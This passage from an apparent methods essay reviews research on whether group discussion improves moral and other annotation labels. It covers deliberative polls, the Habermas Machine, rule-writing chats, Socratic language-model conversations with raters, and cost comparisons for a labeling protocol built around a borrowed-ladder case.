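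Before discussion starts, a team can use first-round labels to form groups with people on both sides, as Schaekermann and colleagues did when they gave every group a dissenter. An evenly divided group is more likely to hear both sets of arguments than one with a lone dissenter, who may not argue at all. The team can also let groups submit an X when they don't agree. If about 27% of discussions end without agreement, as they seem to have done in Buenos Aires, then requiring a number from every group would mean that more than a quarter of the joint labels came from someone giving in under pressure or from a compromise.

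### Why the middle is no safer

Whether a group becomes more extreme (polarization) or more moderate (depolarization) is not a reliable sign of how well its discussion went. Members can become more extreme without stirring each other up, or more moderate without listening to each other.

"Extreme" here refers only to a position on a scale, as Sunstein stresses, and the researchers chose the scale. Suppose three people rate the acceptability of torturing a dog for fun. Two give it 0, and the third, who thinks animals can't suffer, gives it 9. They compromise on 4, which is closer to the midpoint than their original average of 3. The group has depolarized, but almost anyone would say its label has become worse. If the third person had instead learned that dogs feel pain and moved to 0, the group would have polarized and its label would have improved.

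Sunstein speculates that the antislavery movement and the Nazi movement both grew partly through cascades, in which people adopt a view largely because others seem to hold it. Both took their members far from what had been ordinary opinion. The antislavery movement took them towards a moral truth that most people now accept and the Nazi movement took them towards atrocity, so the distance from ordinary opinion did not show whether a movement was right.

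A group's agreement on a compromise can even depend on some members being wrong. In *Ill-informed Consensus or Truthful Disagreement?*, Stein, Romeijn and Mäs simulate a group with two factions. Each faction would do best under a different option, and a third option is second-best for everyone. Members who knew all the facts would disagree, so the group can reach a consensus only while some are mistaken about which option they prefer. The modelers built this conflict into the simulation, and people judging a stranger's conduct usually have no personal stake. But two raters with different moral principles are in a similar position if each would reject the compromise after thinking it through.

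A group's reasons for moving are better evidence of whether its final rating is good than the direction it moved. In the example with reasons and excuses, both groups sensibly pooled their arguments. One moved from 6 to 8, and the other, whose members started on both sides of 5, converged on 5. Whether either rating is good depends on whether the arguments were sound and whether an important one was missing.

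A label in the middle also needs more explanation than one at the end. Three raters who settle on 5 for the ladder case may think that the woman's act was a minor wrong or that the neighbour's request and the lack of harm cancel out, or they may just want to move on to the next case. The team could privately ask each rater how confident they are and what change to the story would move their answer to 2 or to 8. A rater with a considered view might answer 8 if the neighbour had said no outright, and 2 if the woman had tried to phone him first. A rater who only chose 5 as a compromise will find that question much harder.

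## Deliberative polls and mediated citizen groups

In a deliberative poll, a format developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, organizers bring together a random sample of the public, often for a weekend, give them information and time to talk, and then ask each person privately what they think. By contrast, most of the groups described so far talked for a few minutes with no briefing or chair, and many had to agree on an answer. The polls usually cover public policies rather than one person's conduct, but many raise moral questions, such as what a country owes to refugees.

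### How a deliberative poll works

An ordinary opinion poll records what people think now, often before they have reflected much on the issue. A deliberative poll is meant to estimate what the same public would think if people knew more about the issue and had discussed it with others who disagree. Each step of the polling process addresses a specific concern about discussion.

| Step | Worry it answers |
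|---|---|
| Organizers draw a random sample of the public and pay people to attend | Activists and people with spare time would fill the room |
| Participants answer a questionnaire privately before they see any materials | Nobody could tell afterwards whose views had changed |
| They receive a briefing that people on opposing sides have checked | A group would hear only the arguments its members already knew |
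| They talk in randomly formed groups with a trained moderator | Like-minded people would sit together, or a few would do all the talking |
| Each group puts questions to experts who disagree with one another | Factual mistakes would spread through the group |
| Participants answer the same questionnaire privately again | People would say whatever their group wanted to hear |
| A control group answers both questionnaires but does not take part | Opinions might have changed anyway |

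Participants don't vote, raise their hands or try to reach a consensus. Because they don't have to agree on a joint answer, they have less reason to give way than the groups in Munich had. Participants may still feel some pressure, because they can guess what most of their group thinks and may want to agree with people they have spent a weekend with.

### America in One Room

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes America in One Room, a deliberative poll that brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. Participants discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13. They rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor) before and after the discussions. A control group of 844 voters answered the same questions at about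 the same times.

The researchers concentrated on 26 proposals that sharply divided Republicans from Democrats. Some of the changes were very large:

| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before they can apply to live in the US | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Let fewer refugees settle in the US | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
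| Give every newborn child a government-funded bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |

The parties' average ratings moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals, while the control group's views hardly changed. Participants also warmed towards the other party, by 13 points among Democrats and 14 among Republicans on a "feeling thermometer".

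Fishkin and colleagues call this depolarization, by which they mean that the two parties moved towards each other or ended up on the same side. This doesn't require anyone to move to the middle of the scale. On sending undocumented immigrants home, the Republicans' average fell from 7.9 to 5.3, and the Democrats' fell from 3.3 to 2.4, further from the midpoint. On the bond for newborns, both parties became more opposed. If people had only been compromising, the parties would have moved in opposite directions, so these changes look more like persuasion.

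Participants who started at 0 or 10 could only move inwards, and some would have done so by chance. But on all 26 proposals, participants who began at opposite ends converged more than people in the control group who had also begun there.

The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 less divisive proposals. Fishkin and colleagues had expected discussion to matter most on divisive issues, because partisans had probably formed their views after hearing only one side. This fits the earlier explanation that groups shift when members hear arguments new to them, although parties that start close together also have less room to converge.

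### Did the briefing do the work?

The control group shows that the weekend as a whole changed people's minds, but not which part did. A labeling team would want to know, because a written briefing costs much less than a discussion.

Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, separated the effects of discussion from those of briefing in a poll held around New Haven, Connecticut, in 2002. The 133 participants received briefings on two local issues, the future of the airport and whether towns should share tax revenue from new businesses. Half the groups discussed the airport first and half discussed revenue sharing first. Everyone answered the questionnaire after the first session, when they had been briefed on both issues but discussed only one.

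Discussion accounted for nearly all of the change in opinion on revenue sharing. On a scale from −1 to 1, people who had discussed it moved 0.31 towards voluntary revenue sharing among towns. Those who had discussed the airport instead moved 0.01 away from it, although they had received the same briefing. By the end of the weekend, after they had discussed revenue sharing too, they had moved 0.32 towards it.

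By contrast, discussion had no clear effect on views about the airport. People who had discussed it moved by 0.17 and those who hadn't by 0.09, a difference that could easily be chance, and neither half changed noticeably afterwards. Most of this smaller shift seems to have come in the period before the weekend, when people could read the briefing and talk to family and friends. Farrar and colleagues suggest that residents already knew the arguments. The main local newspaper had run 74 articles on the airport in the previous year but had mentioned revenue sharing only seven times.

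Fishkin and colleagues cite this poll in their 2021 paper as evidence that information alone changes few opinions, but only the revenue-sharing result clearly supports this claim. Each session also combined group discussion with questions to experts, so participants may have learned more from the experts than from one another.

*Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation* (Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) compared group discussion with guided individual thinking. In 2017, 198 constituents of two US senators discussed immigration in small online text chats. Another 102 worked through the same videos and questions by themselves, on screens that made it hard to rush. A control group of 102 could skip the materials.

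People who had talked scored 9 percentage points higher than the control group on questions about whether they had learned something or changed their minds, and those who had worked alone scored 5 points higher. On a factual quiz, those who had worked alone gained slightly more than those who had talked, 7 points against 4, though that difference could be due to chance.

Other evidence is also mixed. In a citizens' jury studied by Goodin and Niemeyer and mentioned by Minozzi and colleagues, attitudes changed most before the discussion, but the study had no control group. *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse* (Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues, 2020) reports a nationwide experiment in Tanzania on how to use natural gas revenue, and attributes the changes in opinion to deliberation and not to information alone.

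Discussion may add most when an issue is new to people, but it is hard to say how new a moral case is. Raters have never heard of the particular case about a borrowed ladder, but they have probably had views about borrowing without permission since childhood.

### Do advantaged members lead the others?

Young and Sanders feared that privileged people would steer any discussion. Researchers tested this with data from 21 deliberative polls, covering 372 small groups and 139 policy issues. For each group and issue, they checked whether the group's average moved towards the initial view of its advantaged members, meaning men or people with above-median education or income. For example, if a group starts with an average of 6 out of 10, its men start at 7 and the group ends at 6.5, it has moved towards the men.

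If advantaged members had no extra influence, groups should move towards them about half the time. Groups did so in 45% of cases for one kind of advantage and in no more than 49% for any other. Advantaged and disadvantaged members tended to move towards each other.

There was also little sign that discussion made groups more extreme or their members more alike. Groups became more extreme in about 45% of cases. Members' views became more alike in about 60%, but usually only slightly. The average participant still moved by about two points on a ten-point scale.

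These results show that discussion need not polarize a group or give its most privileged members control. But they come from moderated groups with balanced materials, so they are weak evidence about how five raters would behave in an unsupervised chat. The measure would also miss a group that followed its most talkative member if that member was not privileged, such as a woman with little money. It also doesn't show whether members took one another's reasons seriously, which was Young's concern about internal exclusion. Minozzi and colleagues found no evidence that women, people of color, people without a degree or those who dislike conflict benefited less from discussion, but their sample was too small to settle the question.

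### Materials, volunteers and fading effects

Organizers choose the briefing and the experts, so they could push participants towards a conclusion without meaning to. In Dallas, an advisory committee whose members held differing political views checked the materials, and more than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. The changes also didn't all favor one side, as participants moved to the left on four of the five subjects and to the right on the economy.

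Even a committee of Republicans and Democrats can approve a briefing that omits an argument neither party likes. Every group would then miss that argument, so agreement among forty groups that read the same briefing is weaker evidence than it looks. Organizers could test how much the briefing affects the groups' judgments by having two teams with opposing views write separate briefings and randomly assigning half of the groups to each.

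Another objection is that people who attend differ from those who decline. In New Haven, only 133 of the 1,032 people interviewers reached (about 13%) attended. They resembled the others in income, gender and race but had somewhat more education. Even if the two groups had matched on all these traits, they might not have been equally open to persuasion, since people who give up a weekend to discuss local taxes with strangers may be unusually willing to listen. The random order of topics makes the comparison between discussion and briefing fair, but only for the kind of people who attend.

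The effects may also fade. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) surveyed the Dallas participants and the control group again ten months later. Participants' policy views had moved most of the way back to where they started, and the effect relative to the control group seemed to have disappeared.

But their voting intentions differed greatly. Shortly before the 2020 election, participants preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 28.2 points, while the control group did so by 3.8. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to a lasting rise in political engagement. It is remarkably large for the effect of one weekend a year earlier, and some of it may reflect who took part or who answered the later survey. In *The Long-Term Effects of Deliberation Among First-Time Voters*, Siu is using two follow-up surveys to look for lasting effects among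 more than 400 young people who joined a similar poll in July 2024.

Fishkin and colleagues reply that fading doesn't defeat the purpose of a deliberative poll, which is to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh. Afterwards, participants forget details and go back to their usual news and friends. This is a good reply for a team that wants considered judgments, because someone who has forgotten half the arguments isn't better placed to judge, but it is less convincing if the team wants settled convictions.

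### The Habermas Machine

Deliberative polls are expensive. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested a faster format in which participants never talk to one another. Instead, they write privately to an AI system, which drafts a statement that the whole group might endorse. The researchers named the system the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher whose rules for discussion were described earlier. More than 5,700 people in Britain took part in the experiments.

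A round takes about fifteen minutes. About five people each write a short paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts sixteen possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system picks the draft that would win an election based on the predicted rankings. It repeats this to produce several statements, which the participants rank themselves. They then criticise the winning statement in private, and the system writes new versions that take this into account.

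To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as the mediator. The mediators were trained and could earn a bonus if the group preferred their statement. Participants chose the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements tended to be longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. However, the human mediators were not professionals. Outside judges also saw no reliable difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summarised the group's opinions or whether they included the minority view.

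The statements represented dissenters fairly well. The researchers used another model to place each opinion and statement on a line between "agree" and "disagree", and estimated how much weight the minority's opinions had received. On average, the minority made up 29% of a group and received 29% of the weight in the first statement. Its weight rose to 36% after the round of criticism. These weights reflect only the position a statement took, and a statement could move towards the minority's conclusion while leaving out its best reason.

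Participants also rated their own positions privately before and after each session. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the two sides, so a group split 80% to 20% scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In the first main experiment, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. In 75 other groups, people read and rated one another's opinions without a group statement, and agreement did not change.

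Reading other people's views was evidently not enough to make members' views converge. A good statement may have helped them find a position they could share. They may also have learned from it what the group seemed to think, in which case some could have been following the group. The machine may not be essential for convergence, since views also converged in rounds where a human mediator's statement won.

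Private views moved towards the majority even though the revised statements gave the minority extra weight. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. A majority has more members who could switch sides, so random switching would have made the minority grow more often. These figures therefore probably understate the majority's influence.

In a virtual citizens' assembly, 200 people chosen to represent the British population used the system to consider nine questions. The groups' views moved in a similar direction on five of them. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change. But the same system drafted every group's statements, so a slant in its writing could have moved all the groups the same way. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups shifted more when their statements leaned towards one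 side and found no reliable link. Their test would not have detected a tendency to emphasise some reasons over others.

The system also doesn't check facts, so misinformed participants may get a statement that repeats their errors. If the second model predicts the preferences of fluent writers more accurately than those of people who struggle to express themselves, it will favor the fluent writers, much as Young thought ordinary debate does. The experiments used versions of Chinchilla, which is far weaker than current models. A newer model could draft better statements and catch factual errors, but it might also be better at persuading people to drop sound objections.

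Raters can all endorse a statement without agreeing on a moral label. All five ladder raters might accept "She should have respected his request, though she did no harm" and still split three to two on whether she did wrong.

### Informed opinion is not moral accuracy

Even a flawless deliberative poll would show only what an informed public thinks. Fishkin and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that some theorists value such methods for finding better answers, but they offer their own as a way to clarify what the public wants.

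Improvement in factual knowledge is easy to check. In New Haven, participants answered 37% of factual questions correctly at the start and 59% at the end. Their opinions about revenue sharing were then better informed, but not necessarily more just.

A representative sample also reproduces the public's prejudices. If a society where nearly everyone accepted slavery had held a deliberative poll on it, the briefing might have balanced two views about how masters should treat slaves, and an informed majority might have approved of slavery itself. The people most affected may also be absent. The Dallas sample contained only registered voters and so had no undocumented immigrants, although many participants talked about undocumented relatives or acquaintances.

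### Adapting the format to thousands of short cases

In Dallas, 523 people completed the weekend and rated 47 proposals. If each of the roughly forty groups had discussed 47 different cases, they could have covered about 1,900 in a weekend. At that rate, a dataset of 10,000 cases would take six weekends. Only one group would discuss each case, so there would be no way to see whether another group would have disagreed. Nobody could write and check a balanced briefing for each case either.

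The Habermas Machine is quicker but still slow for this purpose. If five people spent fifteen minutes on each case, 10,000 cases would take 12,500 hours of participants' time. Five raters working alone, each spending a minute per case, would need about 830 hours in total.

A team would therefore have to organize discussion around questions that recur in many cases, such as how much an owner's wishes matter when ignoring them does no damage. Participants could read a short briefing on one such question, discuss it using a few examples, and then privately label many new cases.

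This works only if people apply what they learn to cases they haven't discussed. The participants who learned to distinguish equality from helping the worst-off did so, but the crowd workers who argued about sentences in Cicero did not become reliably better at judging new ones. A team could test this with the New Haven design before paying for a full dataset. Half of the groups would first discuss borrowing and the other half broken promises, and everyone would then label new cases of both kinds. If discussion carries over, the two halves should label both kinds differently.

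The briefing and the expert panel would also need to change. A briefing on the ladder case that described the risk of damage in detail and mentioned the neighbour's request only in passing would favor one answer. An economist can tell a group how much revenue a tax raises, but no expert can similarly settle how much the neighbour's request matters. Philosophers with opposing views could explain the best arguments on each side, and moderators would have to make clear that participants should weigh these arguments rather than accept them as findings.

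## Labeling procedures that keep discussion and judgment apart

A team that can't organize a discussion of every case can have a few people discuss some of the cases and write down what they decide. Other people then read what they wrote and label alone. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) tested this with Mechanical Turk workers.

Chen and Zhang began by separating two reasons why ratings of the same item vary. An item is ambiguous if each rater is unsure how to rate it, perhaps because the text leaves out something important. Raters disagree if each is fairly sure but they favor different ratings. To tell these apart, they asked each rater for a range of acceptable ratings instead of a single number. Their ambiguity score is the average width of the ranges. Their disagreement score is how far the overlap between ranges falls below what chance would produce.

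Suppose two raters use a scale from 0 (not wrong) to 1 (very wrong) for the ladder case. One accepts anything from 0.1 to 0.3 and the other anything from 0.7 to 0.9. Both ranges are 0.2 wide, so the ambiguity score is 0.2. We would expect about 20% overlap by chance, but the ranges don't overlap, so the disagreement score is also 0.2. If both raters had accepted anything from 0.1 to 0.9, ambiguity would be 0.8. Their ranges would overlap completely, compared with 80% by chance, so disagreement would be −0.2.

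Workers rated the similarity of 50 pairs of words and the toxicity of 50 comments by Wikipedia editors. Forty people discussed items in online chats of two or three. They could leave a chat only after someone had proposed a guideline to prevent similar disagreements. The researchers removed duplicates and made the wording consistent, leaving six guidelines for the word pairs and five for the comments.

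Another 150 workers rated the items independently. A third saw only the items, a third also saw context (a sentence using each word, or the comment an editor was replying to), and a third saw the new guidelines in their instructions.

Context reduced ambiguity by 21.4% for the most ambiguous word pairs and 25.7% for the most ambiguous comments. Guidelines reduced disagreement by 22.2% for the most disputed word pairs and 11.2% for the most disputed comments. Each figure covers the top 10% of items in its task, which is five items.

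Part of these reductions may be due to chance. Items that show unusually high disagreement once tend to show less when different people rate them, even if nothing else has changed. Nobody rated the items a second time under the original instructions, so the size of this effect is unknown. The workers who saw context provide a partial check, because they were also new to the items and their disagreement on the most disputed ones did not reliably fall. But their disagreement also did not differ reliably from that of the workers who saw guidelines.

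Across all 50 items in each task, the guidelines had no significant effect, though average ambiguity and disagreement rose slightly. On the most disputed word pairs, workers who read the guidelines became less sure of their ratings. Chen and Zhang suspect the guidelines made them think of more considerations. That could be an improvement in a moral case. A rater who had thought only about damage to the ladder might reasonably become less certain after reading that an owner's request can matter too.

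### When a few people write the rules for everyone

One of the guidelines for comments was "Statements about policies not people are not considered toxic." Two or three strangers had proposed it in a short chat, after being told that there was no single correct guideline. A rater who thought that a comment calling for a ban on a religious minority was toxic would have to give up that judgment or break the rule.

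Guidelines can therefore spread a few people's views to every rater. They don't seem to have done so very effectively in this experiment, since overall disagreement did not fall. A clearer rule could have much more influence, as could a team that rejected labels for breaking the rule.

Suppose three people discuss whether an owner's request matters when ignoring it does no damage, and write down the majority's view as a rule. If each is independently right 70% of the time, as in the earlier examples, the rule will be right 78.4% of the time. If every rater follows it, their labels will be no more accurate than that, however many raters the team hires. If fifteen raters worked the question out independently instead, their majority would be right 95% of the time. If the rule is wrong, the raters who follow it will all give the same wrong label to every case of this kind.

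A rule such as "count small wrongs as wrong" carries less risk because it only specifies which question raters should answer. Teams could adopt rules of this kind and turn the others into questions. For example, they could ask raters to consider both the request and the damage, instead of stating that a request doesn't matter if there is no damage. A team could also have several groups write guidelines separately. If two groups write opposite rules, the instructions should include neither.

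*Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes a project in which discussion ended before labeling began. The researchers used about 50 pilot samples to find unclear or missing rules, answered annotators' questions and revised the guidelines. Five annotators then labeled each sample independently, and the researchers kept the remaining disagreements. All five annotators chose different labels in only about 1% of cases, which the researchers take as evidence that unclear guidelines were not the main cause of disagreement. This evidence is weak because an unclear rule usually has two plausible readings and would split annotators into two groups, not five.

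Detailed rules don't guarantee agreement either. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), people and language models applied the same long definitions of harmful content to conversations. Three people were not unanimous about harassment 43.4% of the time, and three models from different companies were not unanimous 37.9% of the time. When the human majority disagreed with the model majority, the people had often put the conversation in a related category without checking it against the definition. A team that adds a rule after every disagreement may end up with rules that raters don't use.

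### A language model that questions each rater

Raters can also discuss a case with a language model instead of with one another. Khadar and colleagues built a system for this and tested it with 133 people, using the sentences and product reviews from the 2018 experiment by Schaekermann and colleagues. Each participant labeled one sentence and one review and then discussed both labels with the model, replying at least twice about each. The participant could then change either label.

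The researchers instructed the model, Claude 3 Haiku, to behave like Socrates by asking for evidence and reasons, pointing out inconsistencies and leaving the conclusion to the participant. In one conversation, a participant said a review was sarcastic because of its title, "Love at First Sip? Not". The model asked whether a plainer title would change the answer, and the participant said it would.

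Accuracy on sentences with an answer key rose from 53.5% before the conversation to 64.8% afterwards. The workers in the 2018 experiment finished at 48.9%, but they were not a control group. They came from a different platform, labeled far more texts each and started out less accurate.

The improvement is also small in absolute terms. Of 71 labels, 38 were correct before the conversation and 46 afterwards. The correct answer was "no" for 45 of them, meaning that the sentence did not express that the person had lived or died in the place. Correct labels rose from 20 to 29 on those 45 and fell from 18 to 17 on the 26 where the correct answer was "yes". Somebody who answered "no" every time would have been correct on 45 labels (63.4%), one fewer than the participants were after talking to the model.

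Anything that pushed participants towards "no" would therefore have raised their accuracy, and the model sometimes pushed them that way. It wrongly told some participants that a sentence had to state the relation outright, when the task also allowed implied relations. Khadar and colleagues report that the model corrected misunderstandings more often than it caused them. Still, the accuracy figures can't show how much of the gain came from better reading.

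Participants changed 6.2% of their sarcasm labels, compared with 11.4% in 2018, a difference that could be due to chance. Across both tasks, the share of labels they felt "very sure" about rose from 57.5% to 85.3%, while in 2018 it had hardly changed. Confidence rose much more than accuracy did, possibly because the model's most common type of message approved the participant's label. One participant called the experience "an echo chamber", and another thought it would be easy to "steam roll the AI". A team that gives more weight to confident labels could be badly misled by this kind of confidence.

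Private conversations with one model also don't keep raters' errors independent, because the model's usual questions and replies can influence all the raters in the same direction. A central person had that kind of influence in Becker's networks. If the model's questions are always about who was harmed, for example, raters may come to see the ladder case mainly as a question about harm. A team could check for this by randomly assigning raters to different models, or to different opening questions, and comparing their labels.

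*Beyond argumentation*, a Stanford working paper, provides a better test of whether such conversations change people's views because it randomly assigned participants to conditions. Its two experiments on disputed American policies had 5,000 participants. Some had a Socratic conversation with an AI system that asked them to state their supporting arguments. In the first experiment, others wrote reflections alone or used an AI system that corrected their grammar or helped them manage their emotions. In the second, the only comparison was with grammar correction.

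People with extreme positions became more moderate after the Socratic conversations, especially about abortion. They also gave more money across party lines. The transcripts suggest that they had considered other perspectives more, but their arguments had not improved.

The shift occurred mostly among people who had been unsure of their views and those who were easily influenced by political leaders. They may have been responding sensibly to new considerations, or they may be easy to sway in any direction. Only some of the change remained a month later, and participants' views changed little on issues they had not discussed, so a team can't rely on one good conversation about borrowing to improve a rater's labels for broken promises.

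### Written reasons and simulated debate

Raters can exchange reasons in writing without talking. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, compared written reasons with a long series of discussions. Two experienced mathematics educators had spent six months developing a codebook, a set of labels and rules for classifying what tutors do, such as giving a hint or praising a student. Each week they labeled new material alone, discussed their disagreements until they agreed, and revised the rules. Each estimated that the project had taken about 300 hours.

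The same two experts then spent about three hours each working alone, labeling 60 difficult utterances and writing a reason for each label. A language model used these labels and reasons to revise the earliest version of the codebook. Six models labeled 4,032 utterances with each version, and the researchers compared the combined results with labels the experts had agreed on. The combined results matched the experts' labels 53.4% of the time with the earliest codebook, 57.8% with the codebook from six months of discussion, and 64.9% with the one based on written reasons.

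The result suggests that experts can put much of what they have learned into short written reasons without meeting again to discuss each case. It doesn't show that three hours of writing can replace six months of discussion, because the experts had already had the discussions and their reasons drew on what they had learned from one another. Human raters might also find the more successful codebook less useful, since a model wrote it and other models applied it.

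He and colleagues also tested whether models could simulate the experts' discussions. They took 336 utterances on which the two experts had at first disagreed and gave two copies of GPT-4o the experts' original labels, one expert's to each copy. The copies then debated for up to ten rounds and reached the experts' final agreed label in 52.1% of cases. When each copy also had a personality based on one expert's doctoral thesis, the figure was 47.6%.

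If the experts always settled on one of their two original labels, a coin toss would have matched them half the time. The researchers counted debates that ended without agreement as failures, and excluding these raises the figures to about 59% and 53%. When the copies also had to choose their own starting labels, the full set of labels after debate was no more accurate than that of the better copy working alone.

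GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models might predict the experts better. But in this test, two real experts had already discussed every case, so the predictions could be checked against their conclusions. Most moral datasets lack such discussions, so a team that simulates a debate between its raters usually can't check the result. It should not store the simulated outcome as a human label.

### Discussion in existing moral datasets

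Teams that build moral datasets often include some discussion but seldom measure what it changed. In *MFTCXplain* (Trager, Vargas and colleagues, 2025), annotators sorted 3,000 tweets in four languages into moral categories, such as care or betrayal, and highlighted the words that supported each label. Two people labeled every Portuguese tweet and then held one round of discussion about their disagreements. Trager and colleagues write that this cleared up some misunderstandings and improved agreement. All the kappas they report are above 0.60, and four are above 0.80.

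The kappas from before the discussion are not reported, so the improvement could be anything from slight to very large. The English, Italian and Persian tweets had only one annotator each, so nobody can calculate agreement for them. The highlighted words are more helpful. If two annotators both choose "betrayal" but highlight different phrases, a user of the dataset can see that they may have had different reasons.

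In *Annotator in the Loop*, Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues (2024) hired two groups of four raters for ten weeks to label 11,973 comments from news sites for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and moral outrage. Each group had three 90-minute training sessions, in which raters labeled examples alone and then compared their answers. The researchers revised the definitions based on the raters' feedback and left them unchanged after the training. Each group also met weekly to discuss comments its members had found difficult.

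The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa. On average, alpha was 0.248 higher than in an earlier dataset labeled by crowd workers who had no contact with the researchers. For moral outrage, it rose from 0.300 to 0.532.

Discussion may not have caused all of this increase, because the researchers had also interviewed the raters before hiring them, trained them for hours and paid them by the hour. The increase also does not show that the labels were more accurate, as Schmer-Galunder and colleagues point out. None of the seven raters who described their politics placed themselves in the center or on the right, and one said that it was hard to remain unbiased about far-right politics. Weekly meetings could have helped the raters understand the definitions, but they could also have strengthened assumptions the raters already shared about whose outrage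 sounds reasonable.

In *The Moralization Corpus*, labels differed between annotators who were newer to the project and those who had worked on it longer. Five annotators read the same instructions and decided which of 150 passages used moral values to press a demand. The two student assistants, who had been on the project for a few months, marked 23% to 24% of the passages. The three experts, who had worked on it for more than a year, marked 38% on average and agreed with one another more than the students did.

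The paper attributes the difference to the experts' familiarity with the project's definition, which is broader than the everyday idea of moralizing. There were only five annotators, so other differences between the two groups could also have contributed. The experts' labels are probably better for applying the project's definition, but the students' labels may be better for finding out what ordinary readers would notice. A rater can also apply a broad definition too broadly, as the language models did when they marked 59% of the passages.

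Three experts, who took a broader view of moralizing than the earlier annotators, reviewed passages those annotators had not marked as moralizing and added 278 of them to the moralizing category. They did this only for the test set because the work took so long. Their review is the main reason moralizing passages make up 45% of the test set but 18% of the training data. A system trained on these labels would learn a narrower idea of moralizing than the one used to test it.

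### A protocol for the ladder case

A team could combine the more promising parts of these procedures. It would first run a small pilot to settle what "wrong" means, so that raters don't spend their discussions on vocabulary. Five raters would then label every case alone, state how confident they are and write a one-sentence reason. For the ladder case, the labels split three to two.

Nine other raters, who have not seen the case or the earlier votes, would then each label the case alone and write down their reasons. The team would sort them by these first labels into three groups of three, with both answers in each group where possible. Each group would discuss the case separately for a few minutes. Nobody would have to agree, and pay would not depend on agreement. Everyone would then label the case again in private, and anyone who changed their label would write down why.

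Using new raters also avoids penalizing people with minority views. Khadar and colleagues warn that these people will work more slowly and earn less if a team sends raters to discussion only when their labels are unusual.

The records for the ladder case might look like this:

| Group | First labels | Second labels | Reason for a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | wrong, wrong, not wrong | wrong, wrong, wrong | "I missed that he had asked her to check first." |
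| B | wrong, not wrong, not wrong | wrong, not wrong, not wrong | (no change) |
| C | wrong, wrong, not wrong | wrong, wrong, wrong | "The other two seemed very sure." |

The vote went from 5–4 to 7–2, but the raters' reasons suggest that discussion had not largely settled the case. The rater in group A corrected a misreading, while the one in group C did not mention the ladder. Group B had both views and stayed divided, which suggests that its members disagree about how much the request matters. A user of the dataset who had only the second labels would see a clear majority and might assume that the case was largely settled.

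A team studying public opinion would use all the first labels, including those from the original five raters, for a total of eight "wrong" and six "not wrong". A team that wants considered judgments would start with the second labels and might ask the rater in group C again a week later. It should not treat the nine second labels as independent, because discussion can correlate the errors of people in the same group. If that correlation is 0.5, each group of three counts as 1.5 independent raters, and all nine raters count as 4.5.

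Two additions would help the team interpret the results across the whole dataset. The nine raters would label a random sample of the disputed cases twice, with no discussion in between, to show how many labels change anyway. The groups would also discuss a random sample of the cases on which the first five raters agreed, since all five may have made the same mistake on some of them.

The team would publish both sets of labels, the reasons, each rater's group and the version of the guidelines. Raters may mention personal experiences when they explain a moral judgment. Khadar and colleagues therefore recommend telling them how the team will use their arguments and controlling who can see the full conversations.

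### What the same money buys

Published pay rates give a rough idea of the cost. Chen and Zhang paid 50 cents for each toxicity rating. The raters hired by Schmer-Galunder and colleagues cost about the same at first, since they earned $15 an hour and had to label at least 30 comments an hour. For discussion, Chen and Zhang paid each person $20 to rate and discuss ten items in an hour, or $2 per item. If the $2 also covers the second private label, having nine people discuss the ladder case costs $18, which would buy about 35 more independent labels.

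Suppose the case has a correct answer and the majority decides, with each discussion group counting as one vote. The table uses the two situations from the earlier calculations. In one, every rater is independently right 70% of the time. In the other, one case in six misleads most raters.

| What the team buys for one disputed case | Errors are independent | One case in six is misleading |
|---|---|---|
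| 35 more independent labels | 99% right | 83% right |
| Three discussions that follow each group's initial majority | 88% right | 81% right |
| Three discussions in which one correct member always persuades the others | over 99% right | 91% right |

If errors are independent, the team should buy more labels, because discussion would have to work almost perfectly to do as well. If one case in six is misleading, a persuasive explanation from one careful reader helps much more than extra labels. Results from real discussions will usually fall between the last two rows, or below both if a forceful member talks a correct majority out of its answer. For a survey of opinion, the 35 labels are the better purchase in both situations.

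For a dataset of 1,000 cases, collecting five initial labels per case would cost $2,500. If 250 cases split three to two, the team could discuss 225 of them for $4,050 and have nine people label the other 25 twice without discussion for $225. Discussing another 25 cases on which the first raters agreed would cost $450. The total is $7,225, not counting the time of whoever organizes the groups. The same money would buy about fourteen independent labels per case.

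The first five reasons can help the team decide which disputed cases are worth $18. If both raters who answered "not wrong" wrote that a request doesn't matter when nothing gets damaged, they know the facts, and a discussion is unlikely to prove either side right. If one of them wrote that the neighbour had never asked the woman to check with him, that rater has misread the story. Asking the rater to reread the last sentence and relabel the case would cost about 50 cents.
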